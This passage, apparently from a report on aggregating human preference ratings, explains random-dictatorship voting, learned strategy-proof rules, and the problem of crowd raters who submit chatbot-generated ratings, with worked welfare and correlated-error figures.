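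The other rule is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and does what that person wants. Lying can't help, because a report matters only if its author is picked, and then the truth gives the best result. In the example it chooses the gentle answer with a probability of 0.6, and expected average welfare is

0.6 × 5.8 + 0.4 × 7.2 = 6.36

compared with 7.2 for the best answer and 5.8 for the majority's choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model can give everyone the same expected welfare as this lottery, so a developer wouldn't have to hand the system to one person. A more serious drawback is that the lottery never picks a compromise. Suppose a third answer starts gently and then gives the figures, and that the 600 would rate it 6.9 and the 400 would rate it 8.9. Its average is 7.7, the highest of the three, but it is nobody's favourite.

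Developers can also train an aggregation rule by computer and penalise it whenever someone could gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) reviews this approach, which researchers have developed mainly for auctions. The approach allows more flexible rules, but the computer has to search for profitable lies during training. A weak search can miss lies that a stronger one would find, so a rule can look safe when it isn't.

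### Raters who ask a chatbot

Some people who are paid for their own answers now get them from a language model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46 percent of crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used one when asked to summarise medical abstracts. In a 2025 study by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 34 percent of participants recruited through Prolific said they had used AI to help with open-ended survey questions. Both figures are for writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort, so the share is probably lower when people only click on a number.

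Software can now complete a whole survey unaided. Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of attention checks. This result does not show how often software completes surveys in practice, but it weakens a safeguard that many datasets in this field rely on.

Raters who consult the same few language models can make correlated errors, even if they have never met. Suppose a third of 1,000 raters submit a language model's ratings, and the errors of any two raters in that third have a correlation of 0.39, the figure that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports for models that grade text. If everyone else errs independently and all the error variances are equal, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 23 independent ones. If that third all submit identical ratings from one model, the equivalent number falls to about 9.

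When raters use a language model to produce their ratings, the usual quality checks may make the problem worse. The model's ratings can stay much the same when a question is repeated, match those of other raters who use it, and remain consistent through a long session, so a developer who rewards consistency would give them extra weight. To look for the problem, a developer can have a random subset of raters judge the same answers in a supervised room without a phone or browser. A clear difference between their ratings and those made at home would be a warning sign, though supervision could also have changed what people reported.
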